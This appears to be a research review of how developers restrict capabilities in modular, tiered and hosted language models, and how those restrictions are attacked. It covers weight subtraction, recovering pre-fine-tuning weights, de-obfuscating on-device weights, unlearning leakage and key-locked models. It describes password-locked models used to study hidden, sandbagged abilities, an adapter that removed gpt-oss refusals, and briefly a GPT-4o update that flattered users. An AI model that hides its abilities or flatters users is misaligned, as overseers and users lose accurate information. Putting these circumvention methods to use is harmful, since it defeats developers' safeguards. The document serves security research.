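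The choice matters more for modular models than for ordinary releases, because a modular design gives every user the base weights and therefore the reference point. Rearranging the base once for everyone wouldn't solve this, because all the modules would then fit the same rearranged base and users could merge them as easily as before.

### What a holder can do without merging

All these defenses are designed to keep the protected model useful on its own, so they don't reduce the danger from a module that is harmful by itself.

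A holder can also fine-tune the protected model to add a second skill. Reordering neurons doesn't interfere with further training, since it changes only the order in which the network's parts are stored. Fine-tuning takes data and computing time, but sometimes very little of either. Chung and colleagues restored their prover's tool calling with 100 examples, though adding a new skill may take more. The published tests of MergeBarrier and TRAP² examined fine-tuning after a merge, so they don't show how well the protection works if someone fine-tunes the protected model before merging it.

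Distillation avoids the altered weights. In the house-number test, Wei and colleagues used the protected model's answers to train a fresh copy of the starting model, then merged that copy. The merged model reached 82.3%, close to the 84.1% of an unprotected merge. They expect this approach to defeat any defense that preserves the model's performance, but they call it impractical because it needs extra data and takes more resources than fine-tuning a new model.

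That argument is reasonable for a free-rider who wants to save money and can find good training data elsewhere. It is weaker when the withheld capability depends on data outsiders don't have, because in distillation the protected model supplies the answers. An opponent who wants the capability may also be willing to pay the extra cost.

Merge protection also doesn't stop users from passing one protected model's output to another, as Jones and colleagues did with models they could only query.

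Merge protection is therefore most useful when each permitted module is harmless alone and users lack the data or computing power for anything beyond merging. A provider that keeps its modules on its own servers doesn't need it, since users never get weights to merge.

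## Comparing two releases of a model to recover what separates them

Merge protection aims to stop people from adding weights together, but people can also subtract them. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of a complete higher-tier model leaves the module as a task vector. It is less obvious what people can learn if they have several adapted versions of a model without the original, weights that the developer has disguised, or only the probabilities that two versions assign to words.

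Researchers have tested all of these cases. In almost every experiment, the person making the comparison already had some access to a version with the capability or data in question, so the results provide little evidence about users who have only the base.

### Reading the training from the difference

A task vector can reveal what a model was trained for, even though it is a long list of unlabeled numbers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of base models with that of 33 narrowly fine-tuned versions, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. The differences reflected the fine-tuning subject even when the models were processing unrelated web text. An AI agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models,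 and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. They tested it on 100 models, each with a hidden topic that appeared only after a secret trigger phrase. On a five-point scale, the adapter averaged 4.76 for naming the topic, compared with 1.38 for a method based on asking each model twenty ordinary questions. The approach is still narrow, since an adapter trained to name hidden topics was essentially useless for summarizing news that a model had learned.

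Both methods are intended to help auditors find hidden behavior in a model. They reveal little about a module whose subject is already public, such as virology. They matter more when the subject is confidential, such as an unannounced product.

Comparing two releases can also help someone find a substitute for the training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker has the weights of both the base and the fine-tuned model. Their method used the difference between the weights to choose useful passages from a large public collection. When tested on sorting news stories by subject, a model trained on the chosen passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the original data.

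The method did best on the news test, where it closed about 64% of the gap between random and original data, compared with 41% and 33% on the other two classification tasks. The fine-tuned model also labeled all the passages, including the random ones, so a good deal of the 65% comes from ordinary distillation. In a separate test on general web text, the chosen passages made good training material but were hardly more similar to the original data than random ones were. The method therefore yields text that can train another model but does not expose the confidential documents.

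Even the size of the training set can leak. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures someone had used to fine-tune an image generator. For sets of one to six pictures, their estimates were off by 0.36 pictures on average. The leak is minor, and only someone who already has the adapter can exploit it.

### Recovering an unpublished original

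Some developers publish only fine-tuned versions of a model and keep the original private, often because the original lacks safeguards. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that several versions made with LoRA can be enough to recover the original's weights.

The attacker has complete models with the LoRA adapters already merged in, but not the adapter files or any training data. From one such model, the attacker can't tell which part of each weight came from the original. But a LoRA adapter can make only restricted, low-rank changes to a weight matrix, so models built from the same original still have much in common. With enough of them, only one original is consistent with all of them.

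The table shows the published error scores as a typical error per weight. The third column shows the error from using one fine-tuned version in place of the original.

| Model | Versions used | Error of one version | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, an image classifier | 5 | 5 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator | 5 | 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>−9</sup> |
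| Mistral 7B, trained to follow instructions | 12 | 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| Mistral 7B, then trained on human preferences | 8 | 1 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>−12</sup> |

The recovered models also behaved like the originals. Images from the recovered Stable Diffusion differed from the original's by 0.009 on a scale where zero means identical, while those from a typical fine-tuned version differed by 0.514.

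All three original models were already public, so these experiments revealed no developer's secrets. Horwitz and colleagues also made the Mistral versions themselves, using different random samples of the same training data. They knew of no developer that had released several LoRA-aligned versions of a private model. The Stable Diffusion test was more realistic because its five adapters came from a public sharing site.

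The attack applies only to LoRA, and Horwitz and colleagues expect full fine-tuning to be the hardest case. Higher-rank adapters are harder to separate from the original. In two series of tests on the image classifier, raising the rank from 16 to 32 without adding versions increased the typical error several hundredfold in one and more than ten-thousandfold in the other.

The later paper *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) supports the original finding and offers a partial defense. It reports the same attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where two simple protections failed. Its own method moves the most important part of the base weights into the authorized adapters and keeps the keys in protected hardware on the user's device. With this method, recovery error stayed high even when the attacker had many adapted versions. The method adds less than 1% to the computation, but the paper claims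 only practical resistance, with no cryptographic guarantee.

Fine-tuning undoes more of LoREnc's protection than Ahn and colleagues suggest. LoREnc cut a score for how well images match their captions from 0.267 to 0.118, and fine-tuning on 100,000 examples raised it to 0.231. They describe this as far below the original, but fine-tuning had recovered about three-quarters of the loss. LoREnc also makes the base model useless without an authorized adapter, so it doesn't suit a modular system that gives everyone a working base.

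Someone may be able to recover an earlier model's behavior from a later release alone, without recovering the earlier model's exact weights. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b after training it to reason and to refuse harmful requests, but did not release the model from before that training. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) describes how a Cornell Tech doctoral student approximated the earlier model within two weeks by training a small adapter on ordinary web text. The resulting model answered requests that OpenAI's version refuses and reproduced passages from three of the six books he tried. He said he had recovered the earlier model's behavior "with some error", but not its weights.

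All this work concerns a withheld base model. In a modular system the base is public and the module is secret, so an attacker gains nothing by recovering the base. The method of Horwitz and colleagues also separates each version's adapter from the shared base, but the attacker could already use that adapter as part of a complete model. The method can't recover a module that is in none of the versions. The attack is more relevant to a developer who relies on fine-tuning for safeguards and assumes that nobody can recover the model as it was before fine-tuning.

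### Disguised weights on a user's device

The published case closest to recovering a withheld part by indirect comparison involves models that run on customers' own devices. The developer fine-tunes a public base model on private data and wants customers to use the result without copying its weights. A protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, holds the secrets. It is too slow to run the whole model, so it passes disguised weights to the device's graphics chip, where the customer can read them.

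The owner can also download the public base and use it to remove the disguise, much as Guo and colleagues did with merge protections. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) showed that, in an earlier system, comparison with a public model restored more than 95% of one kind of hidden component to its correct position.

ArrowCloak, a defense published in 2025, aimed to prevent such comparisons. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues defeated it in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026) using only the public base model, ArrowCloak's published design and the disguised weights, without querying the private model or using its training data. Their reconstructed classifiers gave the same answer as the private ones on 94.4–99.5% of test inputs, and accuracy differed by at most 1.6 percentage points. The models were small, including BERT-base and GPT-2, so the result may not carry over fully to large language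 models.

ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as solving Learning With Errors, a cryptography problem that MergeBarrier's designers also cite. Liu and colleagues found that this argument runs in the wrong direction. ArrowCloak's designers rewrote their scheme to resemble Learning With Errors, but they needed to show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve Learning With Errors.

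As Liu and colleagues strengthened the masking, the copy's agreement with the private model on whether film reviews are positive or negative fell from 95.5% to 48.1%. That is no better than guessing between two answers, so the strongest setting stopped this attack from producing a useful copy. But that setting also gives the slow protected hardware more work, and the attack could still recover the hidden order of almost all the weights.

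Changing the obfuscation regularly has a drawback, because each change gives the device's owner another view of the same weights. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) examines an attacker who records these views and combines them with the public base model and up to 1% of the task data.

The customers in these studies had permission to use the private model, and their devices held all of its weights in disguised form. The attacks let a customer with permission to use a module obtain a copy that the developer can't switch off. A user to whom the developer had denied access would have no disguised weights to attack.

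### Text removed by retraining

Sometimes two releases differ because the developer deleted documents from the training data. Exact unlearning retrains the model without those documents, so the new version should contain no more information about them than a model trained on filtered data. But if the old version is still available, comparing the two can help someone find what the developer removed.

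Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019) described this problem early, in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*. They trained a small model on Reddit comments, then retrained it with 940 newsgroup messages added. When they compared the two versions' probabilities for phrases beginning with "Turkey", "Turkey searched an American plane" ranked second. Those words appeared six times in the messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search using only the updated model did not return the phrase in its first 10,000 results.

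They also pointed out that the same comparison works between a public base model and a privately fine-tuned version of it. A modular system always allows this comparison because every user has the base model.

In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested exact unlearning on two language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned each model on a full dataset, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same public model with a tenth of the data removed. The attacker could see the word probabilities of both versions and knew how each deleted passage began. The known text was the first half of each sentence for the MUSE news articles and the biology papers, and the question for TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors.

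The table gives the share of deleted passages that the attacker completed exactly.

| Deleted text | Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (MUSE) | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles (MUSE) | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors (TOFU) | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors (TOFU) | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
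| Biology papers (WMDP) | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers (WMDP) | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Having the new version as well as the old one always helped, but the gain varied widely. On the news articles, recovery more than doubled for Phi-1.5 but rose by only about a seventh for Llama 2. Wu and colleagues found that the gain shrinks as the old version memorizes more of the text, because the comparison then has less to add.

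The biology passages came from general research papers that WMDP, a benchmark best known for testing hazardous knowledge, includes as harmless material. The experiment therefore doesn't show anyone recovering dangerous knowledge. The scoring method also ignores extra words in the output, so some of the "exact" completions may contain the full passage plus other text.

Wu and colleagues also simulated a medical model with 1,000 invented patient records, 100 of which they deleted. The attacker might know a patient's name, birth date or visit date. The exact recovery rate was 14% with the old version alone, 21% with both versions and zero with the new version alone. They trained this model on its records eleven times, compared with two or three times in the other tests. A model trained on each record once would probably leak less.

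In all of these tests, the attacker already had the version trained on the deleted text. A user with only the base matches the "new version alone" column, where recovery never exceeded 1.3% and some successes may have been predictable sentence endings. The study therefore doesn't show that base-only users can rebuild a module. The attacker recovered passages of text but gained no new skill, because the old version already had any skill the text had taught.

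The results matter more for approved users. Someone who is allowed to use a module and can see its word probabilities might recover more of its private training text by comparing the module with the public base model than by querying the module alone. Shi and colleagues did not use such a comparison when they extracted 0.7% of documents from FlexOlmo's math expert.

With approximate unlearning, comparing the two releases added at most two percentage points in the TOFU test, because the unlearning had damaged the new release and made it a poorer reference.

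### Defenses and what they cost

Wu and colleagues tested two changes to how a developer trains the new version. The first was to add unrelated text, so that the deleted passages would no longer be the only difference between the versions. Adding ten times as much text as was deleted reduced recovery only slightly and more than doubled the cost of retraining. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues had also found extra data to be an unreliable defense.

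The second change was to add random noise to each training update, an idea borrowed from differential privacy. With enough noise, comparing the versions was hardly better than using the old version alone, but the new version then performed barely better on the remaining data than a model with no fine-tuning. No change to the new version can reduce recovery below what the old version leaks by itself.

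Mixing general text into the original fine-tuning data is an easier precaution against a different leak, the trace of the fine-tuning subject in the model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that this removes most of the trace, although in some cases the model learns the intended material less well.

Developers can also publish fewer sibling versions of a model, which gives attackers less to compare. The results of Horwitz and colleagues support this indirectly, since their attack needs several versions, but they did not test it as a policy. It leaves users with fewer specialized models to choose from, and it fails if other people publish their own adapted versions with the adapters merged in. It also doesn't protect a modular system once even one complete upper-tier model has been released.

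Training each tier from a different starting point would make subtraction much less useful. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) explains that a task vector made for one base may not work on another that had a different random start or different training data. But the paper aims to transfer task vectors to new bases, so this barrier may not last. The policy would also bring back the expense of pretraining a separate model for each tier.

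No one appears to have tested separate starting points as a defense for access tiers, but two results suggest it would have limits. Horwitz and colleagues added a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a set based on 1.5, and the attack easily identified it, so adding a single unrelated version does not hide the others. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues compared the models' probabilities instead of their weights, which worked even when a developer had retrained the new version from scratch. Different starting points would therefore do little to protect the training text from someone who can query both tiers.

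Limiting access to output probabilities is a direct defense against that kind of comparison. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that returning only some of the model's predictions weakened their attack without making the model less useful. Their models were small by current standards, but the attack by Wu and colleagues also depends on probabilities, so a service that returned only text would block it in its tested form. The restriction would mainly affect customers who use the probabilities, for example to judge how confident a model is. Text alone can still leak information. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) inferred from ordinary answers which topics a developer had removed. The restriction also cannot be enforced on downloaded weights, because users can calculate the probabilities themselves.

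Once a developer retires a model's old checkpoints (its saved versions), someone who saved nothing from them can no longer compare them with the new release. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) assumes that developers take the old model offline as soon as they update it, and studies what the remaining model leaks. It does not test how well retirement works. Retiring the old model immediately also forces customers to switch to the new version right away, even if they have built products around the old one.

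Retiring the old version of a hosted model leaves a gap, because attackers may have saved probabilities from it before it went offline. Retirement hardly works for an open-weight release, because developers can't recall published weights. If they delete the documents and publish a retrained model, they could make matters worse for the people who asked for the deletion, because everyone who kept the old version could then compare the two.

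## Tiered Language Models: restricted capabilities locked by a secret key

A Tiered Language Model (TLM) has only one set of weights, whereas comparing access tiers requires two different sets. Everyone downloads the same file, which works as an ordinary language model. Approved users also get a secret key that moves about 5% of the weights to new positions, giving the model capabilities it otherwise lacks. Researchers at Mila (an AI institute in Montreal), McGill University and the software company ServiceNow proposed the design in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, June 2026).

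GRAM and similar designs protect a capability by withholding the module that contains it. A TLM is released with the capability in scrambled form, so its security depends on nobody working out the right arrangement. El Feghali and colleagues argue that withholding adapters goes against open science and prevents outside research into how models work. That argument is only partly convincing, because researchers without the key can study a TLM's weights but can't run the restricted version. The design more clearly benefits organizations such as hospitals, which could run the upper tier on their own machines without sending data to a provider.

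### Passwords typed into the prompt

An older kind of lock uses a secret password that the user types into the prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models with this kind of lock in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to find out whether safety evaluators could uncover hidden abilities. They fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the locked ability without the password.

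On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Examples from one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no example answers because it rewards the model's own correct attempts. This often worked, provided the locked model already got some answers right. In a toy experiment, models trained with the lock from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock.

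Fine-tuning is not always so effective. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning recovered little of the hidden ability in two newer password-locked models, although another method recovered most of it. Typed passwords can also be imprecise. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a lock that opened for near-misses of the password.

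The basic weakness of a password lock is that every user runs a network with the full ability intact. The password only determines whether the model uses that ability, and a little training can make the model use it without the password. El Feghali and colleagues therefore put the secret in the arrangement of the weights instead of the prompt.

### What the key does

A TLM key is a list of swaps. Some exchange an attention head, one of several parallel units in an attention block, with a head in a different layer. Others exchange a neuron in one layer's MLP block with a neuron in another layer's. Each unit moves with its incoming and outgoing weights. The key for the 180-million-parameter model has 2 head swaps and 878 neuron swaps. Applying the key moves weights without changing their values, and applying it a second time restores the original order.

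Some protections against merging also rearrange neurons, but they keep the model's outputs the same. A TLM key moves units between layers, which changes the network's calculation and seriously damages a model that wasn't trained for it. When El Feghali and colleagues swapped 5% of the weights in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, its score on the academic test MMLU fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. A developer therefore can't add a key to an existing model, and has to choose the key first and then train the model to work in both arrangements.

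### Training one set of weights to work in two arrangements

The first stage is joint pretraining, in which the model learns from public text in both its public arrangement and its keyed one. Let *g*<sub>pub</sub> be the gradient from the public arrangement's errors and *g*<sub>key</sub> the gradient from the keyed arrangement's errors. The two groups of weights then learn from different gradients:

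- the 5% of weights that the key moves: *g*<sub>key</sub>
- the other 95%: ½*g*<sub>pub</sub> + ½*g*<sub>key</sub>

The public version still runs with the movable weights in their original positions, but training doesn't use its errors to adjust them. Its predictions can improve only through changes to the other 95% of the weights. This makes it less sensitive to the second stage, which changes the movable weights.

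After joint pretraining, both versions are general language models and neither has the restricted capability. Private fine-tuning then adds it. The developer freezes the 95%, runs the model in its keyed arrangement on private data, and trains only the movable weights. Because the public version contains the same weights, this training could still change its behavior. The developer therefore minimizes a loss with two parts:

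*L* = *L*<sub>private</sub> + *β* × KL(*p*<sub>before</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>now</sub>)

The first part, *L*<sub>private</sub>, is the keyed version's prediction loss on the private data. The second measures how much the public version's next-token probabilities have changed since before fine-tuning, averaged over public text. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The weight *β*, set to 0.1 in the main experiments, controls how strongly training penalizes this change. A smaller *β* lets the keyed version learn the private data better, but the public version's behavior changes more.

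This penalty applies only to public text, and nothing in the formula directly stops the public version from getting better at the private task, so only experiments can show whether a capability leaks. The key also can't lock anything that both versions learned during joint pretraining, so the developer still has to filter sensitive material out of the public text.

### Spanish, instructions and invented people

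El Feghali and colleagues trained TLMs with 180 million parameters on 18 billion tokens of English web text, and TLMs with 650 million parameters on 65 billion tokens. Models this small have no dangerous capabilities worth testing, so they tested three harmless capabilities instead.

Tiered Language Models first fine-tuned the larger model on 4 billion tokens of Spanish. The keyed version's loss on Spanish fell steadily while its loss on English stayed about the same. The public version didn't improve at Spanish or get worse at English. Given the opening "La capital de España es", the public version produced repetitive fragments. The keyed version continued in good Spanish, although it wrote only that the capital is one of the cities of the province of Madrid.

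The second test used Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers. Another language model judged the 650-million-parameter model's responses. Within 500 training steps, the keyed version's win rate rose from about 50% to more than 85%, while the public version's fell to about 15%. The two rates add up to roughly 100%, which suggests that the judge was comparing the two versions with each other. If so, the keyed version clearly outperformed the public one, but the test doesn't show that it follows instructions well by any outside standard.

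For the third test, the researchers invented 400 people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary, and trained the smaller model on their biographies about 25 times. They then gave it three facts about a person and asked for the fourth. The keyed version learned to answer perfectly, while the public version never gave a correct answer.

Invented biographies and a foreign language are among the easiest things to separate from English web text, because a model learns so little about them from that text. The TLM experiments include no subject that overlaps with general text as much as cybersecurity does. Cybersecurity was far harder to remove from GRAM than Lisp was.

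The team also built a 180-million-parameter model with three keys, which unlocked German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. The model learned each language without losing the earlier ones, and the public version's performance barely changed. The tiers have a fixed order, and a user of the third tier applies all three keys. This design suits an organization with rising levels of clearance, but it is less suitable for unrelated subjects because a user who needs only the third capability also gets the first two.

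### Training cost and key size

The main experiments ran both arrangements at every step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for pretraining. In a separate test with a 180-million-parameter model, El Feghali and colleagues ran the keyed arrangement on only one step in twenty. This reduced the extra computation to about 5%, and the keyed version still learned Spanish almost as well. Nobody has reported whether this works in larger models.

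The public version also needs about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. If the two overheads multiply, training a TLM takes about 11% more computation than training an ordinary model of the same quality. Pretraining a second model would add far more computation than that.

Private fine-tuning must fit the whole capability into the movable weights. On Spanish, the keyed version did about as well as an ordinary model in which the researchers trained the same 5% of the weights. Larger keys improved performance on private data but slightly worsened both versions' predictions of general text.

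The key is very small because it lists positions and contains no learned weights. For a fair comparison, El Feghali and colleagues looked for a LoRA adapter that learned Spanish as well as the keyed 180-million-parameter model did. An adapter with 1% as many weights as the model closely matched it. The table compares the key and the adapter at several model sizes.

| Model parameters | Matched adapter | Key, smallest possible size | Adapter size ÷ key size |
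|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 3 MiB | 5.85 KiB | 560 |
| 650 million | 11 MiB | 12.71 KiB | 859 |
| 1 billion | 16 MiB | 16.70 KiB | 995 |
| 200 billion | 3.7 GiB | 539.06 KiB | 7,140 |

Only the first two rows describe TLMs that the team tested, and the larger sizes are calculations. The key sizes are also theoretical minimums. With *N* units and *k* swaps, the number of possible keys is

*N*! ÷ [(*N* − 2*k*)! × 2<sup>*k*</sup> × *k*!]

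and the smallest possible file has just enough bits to identify one of them. The team's real key files are larger, because they list every swap as plain text. Even so, sending a key takes almost no bandwidth.

### Three tests of the lock

Anyone can inspect and modify a published TLM, so good behavior in normal use is not enough. El Feghali and colleagues ran three tests of what someone could learn without the full key.

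In the first, the attacker had the public weights and half of the 400 biographies. The researchers fine-tuned the public version on that half, then asked it about the other 200 people. They did the same with an ordinary model and with a TLM that had not yet had private fine-tuning. All three models learned the half they were given, but none answered correctly about anyone in the other half, even after 100 passes. The first TLM had memorized everyone in its keyed arrangement, but this gave it no advantage over the other two, which had not seen any of the biographies before this test.

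The paper contrasts this result sharply with password-locked models, but the comparison isn't entirely even. Greenblatt and colleagues mostly locked skills, such as writing code, where one example helps with the next, whereas one invented person's salary gives no clue to another's. Their multiple-choice test is a closer comparison because it depends heavily on knowledge, and fine-tuning on some of its questions did recover performance on others. The biography result is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning on some of the TLM's stored facts doesn't recover others, but little evidence about skills. The paper reports no such test for Spanish or instruction following.

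The second test assumed that someone had part of the key. El Feghali and colleagues applied random portions of it, from 5% to 100%, and averaged 100 attempts at each size. The model recalled almost nothing until the portion exceeded 90%, after which accuracy rose steeply. A partial leak of the key would therefore probably reveal little. The researchers compare this behavior to that of a cryptographic secret but say it is not a formal guarantee.

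The third test looked for traces of the key in the published weights. Private fine-tuning changes only the movable weights, so their typical size can differ from that of the other weights. The researchers used these differences to guess which units the key moves. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision (the share of guessed units that belong to the key) and recall (the share of the key's units that were guessed).

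F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A method that guessed every unit would have perfect recall but very low precision, so its F1 would be low.

The attacker's best F1 score was about 54%, for the model trained on biographies. In this test, the attacker knew how many units the key contained and guessed exactly that many. This makes precision and recall equal, so about 54% of the guesses were right. Random guesses would have been right about 5% of the time, so an attacker can learn a good deal from the weights about which units the key moves. The score was 52% for the model trained on Spanish, and the best overall score for the three-tier model was 41%.

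These guesses don't identify which units to swap, and the partial-key test suggests that someone would need nearly all the swaps to recover any facts. El Feghali and colleagues still treat the traces as a weakness that a stronger attack could exploit. They suggest adding a term to the training loss to keep the movable weights about the same size as the others, but have not tested it.

### How much the tests establish

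El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. Larger models might leak in ways that small ones don't, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is more than 600 times the size of the largest TLM they tested. They used stand-ins for dangerous capabilities, and all three tests of the lock used the biographies. Their tests leave out many attacks by people who know how the method works, and they have no cryptographic proof of security.

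A proof matters because the huge number of possible keys only prevents an attacker from trying them one by one. When Liu and colleagues attacked ArrowCloak, they recovered at least 99.92% of its secret weight order in each of six models. ArrowCloak differs too much from TLMs for this result to apply to them, but it shows that a secret with many possible values can still be recovered. *SpanKey* (2026), which describes another way to control a neural network with a secret key, also disclaims any cryptographic guarantee.

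No group outside the original team appears to have published a test of TLMs, so all the current evidence on how well the lock holds comes from its designers. The team has made outside tests easier by releasing eight models with about 20 million to 650 million parameters. The page for McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, one of the smaller ones, provides the key alongside the weights, so anyone can run the model locked and unlocked and check that it works as described.

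### When an authorized user shares the key

El Feghali and colleagues describe one key for each tier, shared by every approved user at that tier. If a single user posts the key online, everyone who has downloaded the model can unlock the restricted capability, even if the lock itself is unbreakable. In the three-tier design, someone with top-level access holds the keys to all three tiers and could leak them all at once.

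The key's small size makes this worse. The team estimates that the key to a 200-billion-parameter model could fit in about half a megabyte, less than many photographs. The matched adapter would take up 3.7 gibibytes, which is still easy to copy but less convenient to share.

The developer has no good way to respond, because it can't recall the published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o too eager to please, but could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that a developer can't update the safeguards in copies already downloaded.

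Replacing a leaked key would require another round of joint pretraining, because a TLM works only with the key it was trained for. The developer could then publish the new model and stop offering the old one, but the leaked key would still unlock every saved copy of the old one. The developer also couldn't tell from the key who leaked it, since all users at that tier have the same one. El Feghali and colleagues say that real deployments will need careful key management, but they don't propose separate keys for each user or a way to revoke a key.

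A developer can keep a module only on its own servers, although a leaked module would be as hard to recall as a downloaded TLM. With a TLM, every download contains the restricted capability, so the developer relies on both the secrecy of the key and the strength of the lock for as long as the capability remains dangerous. That may be acceptable for a licensed dataset that will lose its value in a few years, but it is much riskier for knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen.

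A provider that hosts its model can withdraw one person's access. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement from Thinking Machines, an AI company that itself publishes weights, gives this as a reason to offer monitored access first. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) applies per-user control within a single set of weights. Its system checks a user's identity and then reduces how much of certain parts of the model runs for that user. The provider can change one person's settings at any time, and users have no shared secret to leak.

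Vanagas and colleagues got mixed results with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. On test questions they had not used to choose the settings, the restrictions on biology and chemistry were much weaker than they first appeared, and the restriction on cybersecurity had no effect. Combining restrictions also sometimes damaged skills users were supposed to keep. They state that their method doesn't withstand changes to the weights, so they assume users can only send queries.

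## Modules kept on a server and copied through queries

Vanagas and colleagues assume that the model stays on the provider's servers and that users can only send it queries. These users have no weights to merge or compare, which rules out two of the ways to obtain a withheld module.

Users who are allowed to query the module still see its answers, and they can train their own model on them. Researchers have used this method to make accurate copies of small classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of categories. It is much less clear how well the method would work for a module with a broad capability such as virology.

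### Who gets access today

OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve some cybersecurity capabilities for vetted customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes "selective access" as a strategy the leading labs are converging on.

Anthropic first restricted access to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it didn't plan to make generally available. In April, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) opened the model to eleven partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organizations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) covered the next expansion, in June. Members are now moving to the top tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company enlarged in October. All three tiers include the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but with different safeguards.

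OpenAI's trusted-access program for cyber defense, Daybreak, gives approved customers fewer refusals on general models. Customers in the higher tier can also use separate models that OpenAI trained for cybersecurity.

| Tier | Who can apply | What approval changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals on more general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |
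| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Fewer blocks on defensive work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users each | Fewer blocks on authorized attacks that test a system's security |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users each | Fewer blocks on authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI checks individuals' identities and requires them to register a physical security key. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for evidence such as professional certifications or a testing accreditation. It works with the US government to review applications for Specialized Access.

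In most organizations, an administrator must then assign this access to particular workspaces, projects or roles. OpenAI's customers must also enable Daybreak for each request. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest security model, requires a further approval and a list of permitted network addresses. Even so, OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its vetting measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse."

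Both companies therefore set access by account, and then by model or level of safeguards. Neither describes attaching a cybersecurity module to a shared base.

Some access rules make copying harder. Approved customers can't give outsiders access without separate permission. A security firm can get permission to use Claude on behalf of clients, but the clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, not the model's raw output. Anthropic also retains most participants' data to look for misuse.

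### Loading only the permitted modules

A server can control which modules each user can access. In *SecureLLM*, a 2025 demonstration from MIT, Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of three private databases. When a user connects, the server checks their credentials and loads only the adapters they are allowed to use, so their prompts cannot extract what the other adapters learned.

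Questions that span several databases are the difficult part, because each adapter was trained on only one. Alabdulkareem and colleagues asked the combined model to write database queries and measured how many changes each answer needed, relative to its length. The average error was 0.19 for their best method and 0.78 for adding the adapters' weights together. A single adapter trained on all three databases, but not on questions that combined them, had an error of 0.35.

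That method runs the model separately with each adapter and keeps the highest score for each possible next token. Three adapters therefore take about three times the computation of one. Alabdulkareem and colleagues call the design provably secure, but their argument covers only adapters that the server leaves out. It does not limit what an approved user can copy from a running adapter's answers.

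### Varying the model's capacity for each request

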